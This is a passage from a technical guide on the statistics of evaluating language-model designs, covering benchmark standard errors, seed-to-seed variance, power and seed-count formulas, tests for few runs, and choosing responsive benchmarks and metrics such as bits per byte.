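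An average over k benchmarks has a standard error of √(SE₁² + … + SE_k²) / k, so one small benchmark can account for most of the uncertainty. For example, averaging a 10,000-question test with HumanEval gives a standard error of about 2.0 points at scores near 50%, four times that of the large test alone. Wang suggests comparing the z-scores from each benchmark instead, and combining them if a single figure is needed.

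### Why separated training curves are not enough

When researchers compare two designs' scores throughout training, every checkpoint answers the same questions. If those questions happen to suit one design, its scores can stay higher throughout, so a lasting gap doesn't prove a real difference, though researchers often treat it as proof. Wang describes two models that each answer 100 true-or-false questions the same way every time, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Repeating the test would reproduce the two-point gap exactly, although each score has a standard error of 5 points.

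When prediction noise is much larger than question noise, as in the SWE-bench runs, the curves are a better guide because most of the uncertainty appears as visible fluctuation. A researcher has to measure both kinds of noise to know whether prediction noise is much larger.

### Questions that come in groups

The standard error formula assumes that questions are independent, but many benchmarks include several questions about one passage or the same problem in several languages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten about different passages.

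Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat the group as the independent unit. For a paired comparison, let dᵢ be the difference on question i and d̄ the average difference. The researcher adds up dᵢ − d̄ within each group, squares each group's total, and adds the squares:

SE = (1/N) √[ Σ over groups (Σ within group (dᵢ − d̄))² ]

For single scores, Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10%.

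Benchmark scores vary especially widely when many questions come from the same template. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small model on school maths problems built from templates, which reuse the same wording with different numbers. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when they came from ten templates. A researcher who shortens a benchmark to save compute should therefore sample from as many sources as possible.

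Clustered methods become unreliable when there are few groups, because they estimate the variation between groups from the groups in the sample. With ten templates, 95% intervals made by resampling whole templates contained the correct score only 85% of the time. For SWE-bench tasks from two software projects, the intervals contained it only 53% of the time. Qiu got close to 95% by using earlier results to estimate how similar questions in the same group are, then widening the ordinary interval based on that estimate.

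Comparing two models takes more questions if the gap between them varies between groups of questions. Kotawala examined two models 6.6 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. If the questions were independent, 433 would be enough to detect a gap that size reliably. But much of the lead came from particular subjects, and allowing for this raised the requirement to about 13,600, more than the benchmark contains.

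### Very small test sets

A 95% interval of ±1.96 standard errors also assumes that scores follow a bell curve. This assumption works well with thousands of questions but can fail with a hundred or fewer. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. Bootstrap intervals had the same problem.

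The failure is most obvious at scores of 0% or 100%, where the standard error is zero. A small model that solves none of HumanEval's 164 problems would appear to have an accuracy of exactly zero, with no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which runs from 0% to 2.3% in this case and can be calculated with standard software. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely performed just as well. For paired comparisons on small tests, they recommend a Bayesian method that includes the correlation between the two models. On simulated tests of 500 questions, Kotawala found that the usual paired methods had false-positive rates within about one percentage point of the intended 5%, so the problem mainly affects smaller tests such as COPA, which has 100 questions.

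### Checking whether a benchmark has enough questions

Kotawala proposes reporting the number of questions in the benchmark, N, divided by the number needed, N\*, for an 80% chance of finding a gap of the observed size significant:

q = N / N\*, where N\* = 7.85 × Var(A − B) / gap²

For Gemma and Llama on ARC, N\* is 3,375 and q is 0.35, so the benchmark has about a third of the questions needed. By the rule of thumb, the 1.1-point gap between 52.0 and 53.1 would require about 16,200 questions, roughly twice as many as it would take for the gap to be just statistically significant.

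Kotawala calls a comparison unresolved if q is below 1. This is stricter than requiring significance at the 5% level, since a gap exactly at that threshold has a q of about 0.5. On HellaSwag, Gemma led Llama by 0.46 points with a q of about 0.5, and two standard tests gave p-values of 0.049 and 0.054. That lead is large compared with the run-to-run noise Madaan and colleagues measured on HellaSwag, but borderline once noise from the limited number of questions is included.

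Of 40 comparisons between models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 11 were unresolved by this standard, including all seven with gaps of two points or less. Every gap above five points was resolved. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, four of the nine comparisons between models ranked next to each other were unresolved. This rose to six when Kotawala grouped the questions by subject.

For a single comparison, q contains no more information than the p-value, because it equals (z / 2.8)². The main weakness of q is that it uses the observed gap, so a lucky lead makes the benchmark look more adequate than it is. Before an experiment, it is better to calculate N\* for the smallest gap that would affect the decision. Kotawala also warns against multiplying the result of an unpaired sample-size calculator by one minus the correlation. Many calculators report the number of questions per model, and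 this shortcut then gives about half the correct number, for example, 515 questions instead of 1,028.

### What one trained model per design leaves out

All these methods treat the trained models as fixed. As *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains, resampling the test items shows how a result might change with other items, but not with another training run. Adding questions does not solve this, because a training seed can raise or lower a model's chances of answering many questions correctly at once.

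Wang tested pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. If question-level tests accounted for all the uncertainty, about 5% of these pairs would differ significantly. The share was lower on HellaSwag but higher on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. A researcher who used question-level tests to compare two designs on Natural Questions would therefore too often mistake a lucky seed for a better design.

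Resampling test questions leaves out the variation between training runs, which can be the larger source of uncertainty. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) compares two methods on a task of estimating the direction of a person's gaze. In one condition, the 95% interval based on differences between training runs was about six times as wide as the one from resampling images. In another, with three runs, resampling images indicated a significant advantage for one method, while a test across runs was far from significant. After two more runs, neither analysis found a significant difference.

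In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish conclusions about one trained model from conclusions about the procedure that produced it, including the architecture. They trained 25 copies of BERT, an earlier language model, with different random seeds, and developed a bootstrap that resamples both the seeds and the test questions. With only one run of each design, there are no other seeds to resample, so a significant result supports only the claim that one trained model is better than the other.

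## Calculating the smallest difference an experiment can detect

Before training anything, a researcher can work out how far apart two designs would have to be for the planned experiment to separate them. The calculation combines the noise from training runs with the noise from test questions. Suppose the researcher trains S seeds of each design and tests every model on the same N questions. The measured gap is the difference between the two designs' average scores, and its variance is

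Var(gap) = 2(t² + f²/N)/S + w²/N

The standard error is the square root of this. The three letters stand for different kinds of luck:

- t² is the variance between runs in true accuracy, meaning the score a trained model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. It is large if some seeds produce models that really are better.
- f² is the variance of a single answer between seeds, averaged over the questions. If a share pᵢ of a design's runs get question i right, the variance for that question is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Two runs disagree on it with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so f² is half the share of questions on which two runs of the same design disagree.
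- w² is the variance across questions of the designs' expected gap. It is large if one design is much better on some questions and much worse on others, because the overall gap then depends on which questions the benchmark contains.

The factor of 2 appears because both designs contribute run-to-run noise. If one design is noisier than the other, the researcher instead adds together each design's own t² + f²/N. The last term does not contain S because all the runs answer the same questions, so more runs cannot average out the effect of which questions were chosen. The formula also assumes that the seeds are independent, meaning that the noise in one run does not help predict the noise in another.

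### A worked example

In an invented example, t = 0.005, f² = 0.10 and w² = 0.01. True accuracy then has a standard deviation of half a point between runs, two runs of one design disagree on 20% of questions, and the expected gap has a standard deviation of 10 points across questions. With 1,000 questions and one seed per design, the variance is 2(0.000025 + 0.0001) + 0.00001 = 0.00026, so the standard error is 1.6 points.

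If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the threshold for significance, about half of all experiments would measure a smaller gap and miss the threshold. For 80% of them to reach it, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger. The smallest detectable difference is therefore 2.8 standard errors.

| Questions | Seeds per design | Standard error (points) | Smallest detectable difference (points) |
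|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | Unlimited | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

The last two rows show that only w²/N remains with unlimited seeds and only 2t²/S with unlimited questions. In this case, ten times as many questions help about as much as five times as many seeds. At academic scale, the extra seeds require eight more training runs, which cost roughly $14,000, so longer benchmarks are the better choice where they exist. Their advantage shrinks once f²/N falls below t², which happens here at 4,000 questions.

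The formula also shows how much a paired question-level test understates the error when each design has only one run. The test captures f² and w² but not t². With 10,000 questions, its standard error would be 0.46 points, when the true value is 0.84. Two equally good designs would then appear significantly different 29% of the time instead of 5%.

### How much of the noise is a real difference between models

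Adding questions reduces only the part of run-to-run noise that comes from f², not the part from t². Jordan (2023) separated the two in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* by training a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. On the 10,000 test images, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 points. If each run's errors on different images were independent, the figure would be 0.145, so nearly all the variation came from individual answers flipping between right and wrong. The standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.033 points, which accounts for about 5% of the variance.

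Jordan confirmed this by splitting the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second. Choosing the seed with the highest score would have raised the published score without producing a better model.

To estimate t², Jordan subtracts the part due to flipping from the variance of the scores:

t² = [N/(N − 1)] × (s² − f²/N)

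Here s is the run-to-run standard deviation on the benchmark. With only a few runs, s² is so uncertain that the answer may be negative, and it is better to work with s directly.

The result for CIFAR-10 has exceptions. When Jordan shortened training from 64 passes over the images to 4, the standard deviation rose to 0.56 points, and the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.52. Fine-tuning the larger version of BERT was also unstable, with a standard deviation of 2.24 points on the test set and 2.08 in true accuracy. True accuracy also varied more when the test images differed from the training images. For classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs, its standard deviation was 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 on sketches.

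Extra test data can achieve little in such cases. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned one speech recognition model with six seeds and measured how unevenly it served speakers with different accents. Expanding the test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings made the interval for sampling noise nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds fell only slightly, from 1.27 to 1.22. On recordings similar to the training data, the six runs' error rates differed by just 0.04 percentage points.

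Language-model pretraining is probably closer to these exceptions than to Jordan's main result, because most small models are trained on their text about once and benchmark questions are not much like web pages. Treating t as negligible therefore requires evidence from repeated runs.

### How many seeds to train

For a given benchmark, s² = t² + f²/N is simply the variance that repeated runs of the baseline reveal. If the researcher cares only about the benchmark's own questions, the w² term drops out. Setting the true gap d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for S gives

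S ≈ 15.7 (s/d)²

Halving the gap quadruples the number of seeds. This formula treats s as known. In practice the researcher usually estimates it from the same few runs and has to use a t-test. This correction adds one or two seeds per design:

| True gap, if s is 1 point | Seeds per design, by the formula | Seeds per design, with a t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4 | 6 |
| 1 point | 16 | 17 |
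| 0.5 points | 63 | 64 |

When the number of seeds is already fixed, the same correction raises the multiplier from 2.8 to about 3.8 for three runs of each design, 3.2 for five and 3.0 for ten.

To draw a conclusion about similar questions in general, the researcher has to put w² back:

S ≈ 15.7 s² / (d² − 7.85 w²/N)

In the invented case with 1,000 questions, the short formula gives 20 seeds per design to detect a one-point gap, and the full formula gives 91. With 10,000 questions, six seeds per design are enough. If the true gap is half a point and the benchmark has 1,000 questions, the full formula's denominator is negative, which means that no number of seeds would be enough.

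The least reliable input is usually s. An estimate from six runs could easily be 2.5 times too small or 1.6 times too large, and the required number of seeds depends on the square of s. If six runs suggest that 16 seeds are enough, the true requirement could be anywhere from 6 to about 95. Ginjala and colleagues published a table of seed counts based on six runs and warned that its entries were accurate only to an order of magnitude. They said to read the largest entry, 94 seeds, as "more than anyone will train".

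Small pilot studies also tend to underestimate the standard deviation between runs, which makes the calculated number of runs too low, as Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) point out in *How Many Random Seeds?*. With five runs, the estimate is only about 6% too low on average, but roughly one pilot in six gives an estimate at least 40% too low. In one of their examples, a 40% underestimate reduces the calculated requirement from 17 seeds to 7. They recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs and then more seeds than the calculation prescribes. Few academic groups can do that many runs, but pooling repeated runs from earlier projects serves the same purpose.

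The pilot also has to match the real experiment in training length. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, trained several kinds of network 50 times at each of nine training-set sizes. The variance shrank steadily for some methods as the data grew, but for others it jumped at an intermediate size. At the worst point, a single run landed within 10% of the long-run average only 5.9% of the time. A researcher who had measured the noise with less data, or on a steadier method, would have badly underestimated the noise at that point.

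Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, prefer to define an improvement by how often the new method wins. They suggest that it should beat the old one in at least 75% of pairs of runs. If scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a gap of 0.95 standard deviations. They calculate that detecting it with 95% power takes 29 runs of each method. By the formula above, 80% power takes 18 runs of each.

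### When the runs are not independent

Different seeds do not make runs fully independent if the runs have something else in common. Bouthillier and colleagues show the effect on an average of k runs. If V is the variance of one run's score and ρ is the correlation between runs, the average has a variance of

V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k

As k grows, the first part approaches zero and the second approaches ρV. With ρ = 0.5, a thousand runs would give no more precision than two independent ones.

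They measured how much this matters on five tasks, including image classification and fine-tuning BERT. They changed one source of variation at a time and found that the choice of training and test examples usually contributed the most variance. The starting weights typically contributed less than half as much, about the same as the data order. Automated hyperparameter search added a similar amount, because each search produced different values.

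Most researchers tune a design once and then vary only its starting weights. On the task where this worked best, up to 100 such runs were only as precise as two complete repetitions, each with a new hyperparameter search. Varying everything except the hyperparameters did much better with no extra compute. On some tasks, 100 of these runs were as precise as nearly 100 complete repetitions, though on others they matched only about two. The complete repetitions took 1,070 hours, while the runs with fixed hyperparameters took 21. It is therefore better to let every source of randomness vary unless there is a reason to hold it fixed. Even so, extra seeds cannot average out a lucky or unlucky choice of hyperparameters.

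### Giving both designs the same seeds

A researcher can also pair the runs deliberately, using one seed and data order for run 1 of each design, another for run 2 of each, and so on. The researcher then compares the designs pair by pair. Let r be the correlation between the two designs' scores within a pair. The run-to-run part of the variance falls from 2s²/S to 2s²(1 − r)/S. With r = 0.5, eight pairs would be as informative as 16 unpaired runs of each design.

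In comparisons between architectures, r may be close to zero. Two designs with different parameters cannot start from the same point, even with the same seed. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing in general, but they expect pairing the starting weights to help little when the architectures differ. The data order is easier to share, but the repeated runs described earlier suggest that small disturbances can change the course of training even when the order is the same.

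Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, offer a more favourable setting. They compare different numbers of passes over a limited supply of text, using the same architecture on both sides of each comparison. With 520 million parameters, eight passes over a collection of mathematics and code gave a lower loss than sixteen in all twelve pairs of runs. The gap averaged 0.524 nats (the usual unit of pretraining loss) over the first six paired seeds and 0.509 over six new ones. If the two options were equally good, all twelve pairs would favour the same one about once in 2,000 experiments.

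That agreement reflects the size of the gap more than the benefit of pairing. The largest standard deviation between seeds in their smaller Wikipedia models was 0.036 nats, less than a tenth of the gap. In a closer comparison, at 50 million parameters, 32 passes over the Wikipedia text beat 48 by 0.035, 0.029 and 0.035 nats in three paired seeds. Those differences have a standard deviation of 0.0035, compared with the roughly 0.0028 expected from independent runs, given that each option's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.002. There is no sign that pairing cancelled any noise, but three pairs are too few to measure r, and the two options also trained for different lengths of time.

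Pairing also has a small drawback. A paired t-test on S differences has S − 1 degrees of freedom, while an unpaired test has 2(S − 1), and fewer degrees of freedom mean a higher threshold. For the paired interval to be typically narrower, r has to exceed about 0.6 with three seeds, 0.3 with five and 0.15 with ten. It therefore makes sense to share the data order, which takes no extra compute, but to plan the number of seeds as if r were zero. The researcher should also choose between the paired and unpaired tests before seeing the scores, because picking the more favourable one afterwards produces extra false positives.

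### Tests for three to ten runs

With so few runs, the choice of test can decide whether a result counts as significant. The t-test divides the gap by its estimated standard error. Welch's version, which Colas and colleagues recommend, allows the two designs to have different amounts of noise. A sign test counts the pairs in which the new design does better and ignores by how much. A rank test, such as the Mann–Whitney test, compares every run of one design with every run of the other.

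| Runs of each design | Gap needed in an unpaired t-test (standard errors) | Smallest possible p-value, rank test | Smallest possible p-value, sign test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.78 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2.45 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 0.008 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 2.23 | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 2.14 | 0.0002 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 2.10 | 0.00001 | 0.002 |

With S pairs of runs, the smallest p-value a sign test can give is 2/2^S, the probability that one of two equal designs wins every pair. A researcher with five pairs or fewer therefore cannot get a significant result, however large the gap. The rank test needs at least four runs of each design to reach significance. The t-test has no such limit because it uses the size of the gap, but it relies on the scores roughly following a bell curve. For Wang and Kanamori's three differences of about 0.03 nats, a paired t-test gives a p-value of 0.004 and a sign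 test gives 0.25.

The bootstrap, applied to runs instead of questions, also has no useful lower limit, which is a defect for small samples. If every run of the new design beats every run of the baseline, the new design also scores higher in every resample, and the 95% interval excludes zero. But when two designs are equally good and have three runs each, every run of one design will beat every run of the other 10% of the time. The bootstrap's false-positive rate is therefore at least 10%, when the researcher believes it is 5%.

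Colas and colleagues saw the same thing when they took 42 runs of a single reinforcement-learning algorithm and repeatedly drew two groups from them at random. With fewer than ten runs per group, the bootstrap found a significant difference in about 10% or more of the comparisons, while Welch's test found one in slightly more than 5%. They advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. In another example, they compared two sets of five runs of the same algorithm and got a p-value of 0.031 from Welch's test, and the bootstrap also found a significant difference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) had reported a similar case. It split ten identically configured runs into two groups of five, and their learning curves differed with a p-value of 0.0016.

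In one of their real comparisons, five runs each of two variants gave average scores of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.1. Colas and colleagues calculated that the test would miss a true gap of that size about half the time with five runs of each variant, and about 19% of the time with ten. They then used ten runs of each and obtained a p-value of 0.0037. Their calculation assumed a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction only. The two-sided formula above gives 12 runs instead. Planning around the gap from a pilot, as they did, is also risky, because a pilot can exaggerate the gap by chance and make the next experiment too small.

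Averaging many runs helps little unless the test accounts for the number of runs. Bouthillier and colleagues simulated researchers who accept a new method only if its lead exceeds a fixed threshold of about two standard deviations, the size of a typical published improvement. With one run per method, this rule missed about 75% of the improvements worth having and accepted about 10% of methods that were no better. With 50 runs per method, false positives fell below 5%, but the rule missed about 90% of the improvements because the researchers had not lowered the threshold to match their more precise averages. A test based on how often one method beats the other missed about 30%, with false positives near 5%.

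For three to ten runs of each design, Welch's t-test is the best default. Testing several designs against one baseline calls for a stricter threshold, and Colas and colleagues suggest dividing 5% by the number of comparisons. For ten comparisons, this raises the 15.7 in the seed formula to about 27, so each design needs about 70% more seeds.

### Changing the test questions with every run

More seeds leave w²/N untouched because every run answers the same questions. In fields where one small dataset supplies both the training and the test examples, a researcher can get around this by dividing the data afresh for each run. This is a form of cross-validation. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, examine how much it gains. The average score over K random splits has a variance of

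σ²/K + τ(K − 1)/K

where σ² is the variance for a single split and τ is the covariance between splits, which arises because they reuse the same examples. As with correlated seeds, the variance falls towards a floor, in this case τ.

A common approximation sets τ equal to σ² times the share of the data held back for testing. Under this approximation, if that share is 20%, repeated splitting could never reduce noise more than having five times as much test data would, and most of the benefit would come from the first few splits. Eve and colleagues found that the benefit often lasts longer. In experiments on medical images and fine-tuned language models, 20 splits reduced the noise as much as an elevenfold increase in test data would have. The gain depended heavily on the learning algorithm, ranging in simulations with 200 splits from about fivefold for ridge regression, a simple linear method,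 to fifteenfold for a more flexible one. These figures cover only the noise from limited test data, not differences in true accuracy between the trained models.

Each split needs a new training run, but a researcher who already plans to train with five seeds can give each seed its own split without adding runs. Both architectures should then use the same five splits. The choice of data was usually the largest source of variance that Bouthillier and colleagues measured, and two different architectures can share it exactly, unlike the starting weights.

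The method suits fine-tuning experiments better than pretraining. Standard benchmarks for pretrained models have a fixed set of questions that are not used in training, so there is nothing to re-split, and only adding questions will reduce w²/N.

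## Choosing benchmarks and metrics that respond at small scale

More seeds and more questions shrink the smallest detectable difference, but they help only if the score changes when the design gets better. On many benchmarks, small models' scores hardly change. Before training a new design, a researcher can find most of these benchmarks by looking at how existing models score on them.

### Scores that cannot separate two designs

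MMLU is a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects, so random guessing scores about 25%. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, scored 26.9% after training on four trillion tokens. If a model can answer a share k of the questions without guessing and picks at random on the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/4, so 26.9% corresponds to a share of about 2.5%. A design that doubled this share would score only 28.8%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems without answer options, the same model scored 3.3%. Models at academic scale train on a fortieth as many tokens as OLMo 2 1B and will usually score even closer to 25% on MMLU and zero on GSM8K. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) tracked a 3-billion-parameter model during training and found that, on some Portuguese benchmarks, the model needed between 755 billion and more than a trillion tokens to get 5% above the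 baseline.

At the other end, scores bunch up near the maximum. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later family of open models, lists scores for twelve large models on a multiple-choice version of SQuAD, a reading test. Ten scored between 97.4% and 98.2%. Some of the remaining questions may have wrong answer keys, so a better design has almost no room to score higher. Small models seldom reach this ceiling, but a benchmark that suits them may be useless for repeating the comparison with larger models.

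Even when scores are well between floor and ceiling, the differences between them can be too small relative to the noise. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, compared an ordinary language model with nine diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. They judged COPA too noisy because its 100 questions gave a standard error of 4.8 points. By the rule of thumb for paired comparisons, two designs would have to differ by about 9 points to be told apart. They also found that scores on WinoGrande, a test with two options per question, were at guessing level (50.8%), and that BoolQ scores fell as training compute rose. The developers of Olmo 3 dropped BoolQ because their models usually swung between giving the more common answer and the less common one, which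 changes a model's score without any change in its knowledge.

Changing the format of a benchmark's questions can raise small models' scores above chance. In the standard format of MMLU, the prompt lists four labelled options and the model picks a letter. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the researcher compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer. Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models, which averaged 25.9% in the standard format and 37.5% in the cloze format. The standard deviation between seeds fell from 0.49 to 0.12 points. A larger model they trained began to do well in the standard format only after about 800 billion tokens. Scores in the two formats had a correlation of 0.92 across 70 finished models, so the cloze format is a reasonable substitute while models are small.

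### Signal, noise and their ratio

Heineman and colleagues rate a benchmark by comparing the spread of scores between models with the noise in one model's score:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score of all the models

noise = standard deviation of a model's last n checkpoints / average of those checkpoints

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

Suppose five models of the same size score 40, 41, 42, 43 and 44. The signal is the range of the scores divided by their average, 4/42, or 0.095. If the last five checkpoints of one model score 41.2, 42.4, 41.8, 42.6 and 42.0, their standard deviation is 0.55 and the noise is 0.55/42, or 0.013. The signal-to-noise ratio is 7.3. Dividing by the average allows comparison between measures with different units. When several models have checkpoints, the noise is averaged over all the models.

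Two benchmarks with nearly the same signal can differ greatly in usefulness because their noise differs. Among models with 300 million parameters, the signal was 0.056 on CommonsenseQA and 0.054 on MMLU, but the noise was 0.010 and 0.004. The signal-to-noise ratio was therefore about 6 on CommonsenseQA and 14 on MMLU.

The ratio also depends on model size. On HellaSwag it fell from 40 for models comparable to OLMo 2 1B to 8 for models comparable to OLMo 2 32B, because the scores bunched together near the top. On Minerva MATH, a set of competition problems, it rose from 2.3 to 10.2 as models started to solve some of the problems. A published ratio is useful only if it was measured on models of about the same size, trained for about as long, as those in the planned experiment.

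Published ratios may also use another definition. Madaan and colleagues divide the average score by the standard deviation between seeds, which gives the standard format of MMLU a ratio of 52 even though their models scored at chance level. Their ratio measures how steady a score is between seeds, and chance-level scores can be very steady.

### Does a high ratio lead to better decisions?

A benchmark is useful for choosing between options if small models rank them in the same order as large models do. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, call the share of correctly ordered pairs decision accuracy:

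decision accuracy = pairs ranked in the same order at both sizes / all pairs

If three options rank A, B, C at small scale and B, A, C at large scale, two of the three pairs are in the same order at both scales, so decision accuracy is 67%, compared with an average of 50% from guessing.

Magnusson and colleagues tested how well small models predict which of two text collections will produce the better large model. They trained 1,050 models on 25 collections, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each. They treated the average of the three 1-billion-parameter models as the correct result for each collection. On an average of ten benchmarks, models with 150 million parameters ordered about 80% of the 300 pairs of collections correctly, which leaves about 60 wrong. Among individual benchmarks, ARC Easy gave reliable rankings with a hundred-thousandth of the compute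 used for the 1-billion-parameter models, but BoolQ did little better than guessing until the compute was nearly the same.

Heineman and colleagues used the same models to test their signal-to-noise ratio. Signal and noise each correlated little with decision accuracy on their own, but the ratio correlated at 0.791, which accounts for about 63% of the variation. The ratio is therefore helpful for filtering benchmarks, though there are plenty of exceptions. It also takes much less compute to obtain than decision accuracy, which requires training large models on every option.

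### Replacing accuracy with bits per byte

Accuracy ignores any improvement that does not turn a wrong answer into a right one. Suppose the correct answer is "Paris" and a model gives it a probability of 1/32. A better design raises this to 1/16, but both models still prefer another city, so both score zero. Bits per byte records the change:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the correct answer) / length of the answer in bytes

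"Paris" is five bytes long, so the result falls from 5/5 = 1.0 to 4/5 = 0.8. For a maths or programming problem, the researcher measures the probability that the model assigns to a reference solution. This probability can rise even if the model never solves the problem.

The table compares bits per byte with each benchmark's usual score, such as accuracy or the share of programs that work. Heineman and colleagues calculated the ratios from models with 1 billion parameters. They calculated decision accuracy from how well models with 150 million parameters predicted the ranking at 1 billion.

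| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| ARC, hard half | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| WinoGrande | 4.6 | 3.6 | 49.7% | 75.0% |
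| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 | 41.9 | 68.7% | 65.7% |
| BoolQ | 1.5 | 64.8 | 47.7% | 62.3% |

Decision accuracy improved on 90% of the benchmarks, but the last three rows show that it doesn't always follow the ratio. It rose on WinoGrande even though the ratio fell, and dropped slightly on CommonsenseQA even though the ratio rose nearly eightfold. BoolQ ended with one of the highest ratios and one of the lowest decision accuracies. Its answers are single words, so bits per byte probably depends mostly on how likely a model is to write "yes" or "no" after a question.

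The 76.7% on GSM8K measures only how well bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in larger ones, because Heineman and colleagues use the same score at both sizes. Magnusson and colleagues tested whether the probability of the correct answer in small models predicts accuracy in larger ones. The predictions were right for about 80% of pairs on two programming benchmarks but close to chance on two maths benchmarks. On maths, they rose above 80% only when the larger models were judged by probability too. Models with 1 billion parameters solve so few of these problems that their ranking by accuracy may be mostly noise. Bits per byte is still the better score for small models on maths, but researchers who use it can claim only that one design assigns higher probability to the correct solutions.

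The metric also has to be computed on the answers to benchmark questions, because loss on general text can rank two options in the opposite order. *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo* (Heineman, 2026) presents a comparison of two training collections in which the newer one gave a worse loss on web text but better bits per byte on maths and code.

The advantage of probabilities over accuracy shrinks as models improve. Magnusson and colleagues found that accuracy tended to become the better metric once the small models used more than about a tenth of the target model's compute. A team that moves from 150 million to several billion parameters will probably need to switch metrics. The developers of Olmo 3 keep two sets of benchmarks for this reason, one in bits per byte for experiments with up to about 1 billion parameters and one with the usual scores for larger models.

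### Keeping only the best subtasks

Many benchmarks are averages over subtasks, some of which add more noise than signal. Heineman and colleagues ranked the subjects of MMLU by signal-to-noise ratio and added them one at a time, starting with the best. Using only the top 16 subjects gave a higher ratio than using all 57 and raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. On AutoBencher, a set of about 30,000 questions that a language model wrote from Wikipedia articles, using only six subtasks raised decision accuracy by 5 points. A sample of 300 questions from ARC-Easy had less checkpoint noise than all of AutoBencher, so a larger benchmark is not necessarily less noisy.

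They suggest that a low ratio may indicate faulty questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, 10 were also among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about seven, so this is weak evidence.

The gain in decision accuracy may also be overstated, because the team chose the subjects using the same models on which it then measured the improvement, and settled on sixteen subjects after seeing the results for every number. Some subjects will have ranked high because they happened to separate these 25 collections well. A researcher can check for this by choosing the subjects with half of the models and measuring decision accuracy with the other half.

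Keeping fewer subjects also leaves fewer questions. If every subject had the same number of questions, keeping 16 of 57 would nearly double the standard error from the choice of questions. Decision accuracy does not reflect this added error, because the small and large models answer the same questions and chance differences in the selection affect both. Filtering is safest when many questions remain and the researcher has a separate reason to distrust the removed subtasks.

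### Averaging the last checkpoints

Averaging a model's score over its last few checkpoints takes no extra training. Heineman and colleagues used models of 60 million parameters to predict the ranking at 1 billion, and averaged scores over the last five checkpoints at both sizes. With bits per byte, this raised decision accuracy on the 30-task average by 2.4 points, from 68.9% to 71.3%. With the usual scores, which are noisier, accuracy rose by 15 points, from 62.2% to 77.3%.

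The effect was much smaller on single benchmarks. HellaSwag gained 1.6 points in bits per byte, SocialIQA lost 0.9 and MMLU Pro lost 0.7, while the code and maths benchmarks did not change. ARC-Challenge alone reached 94.6%, far above the 30-task average. A plain average of bits per byte depends most on the benchmarks whose values vary most, which are not necessarily the informative ones.

Averaging checkpoints reduces only checkpoint noise, so the researcher still needs repeated seeds. In the earlier example, the standard deviation was 1.0 point between runs and 0.5 between checkpoints. Averaging five independent checkpoints lowers the combined standard deviation only from about 1.1 points to 1.02.

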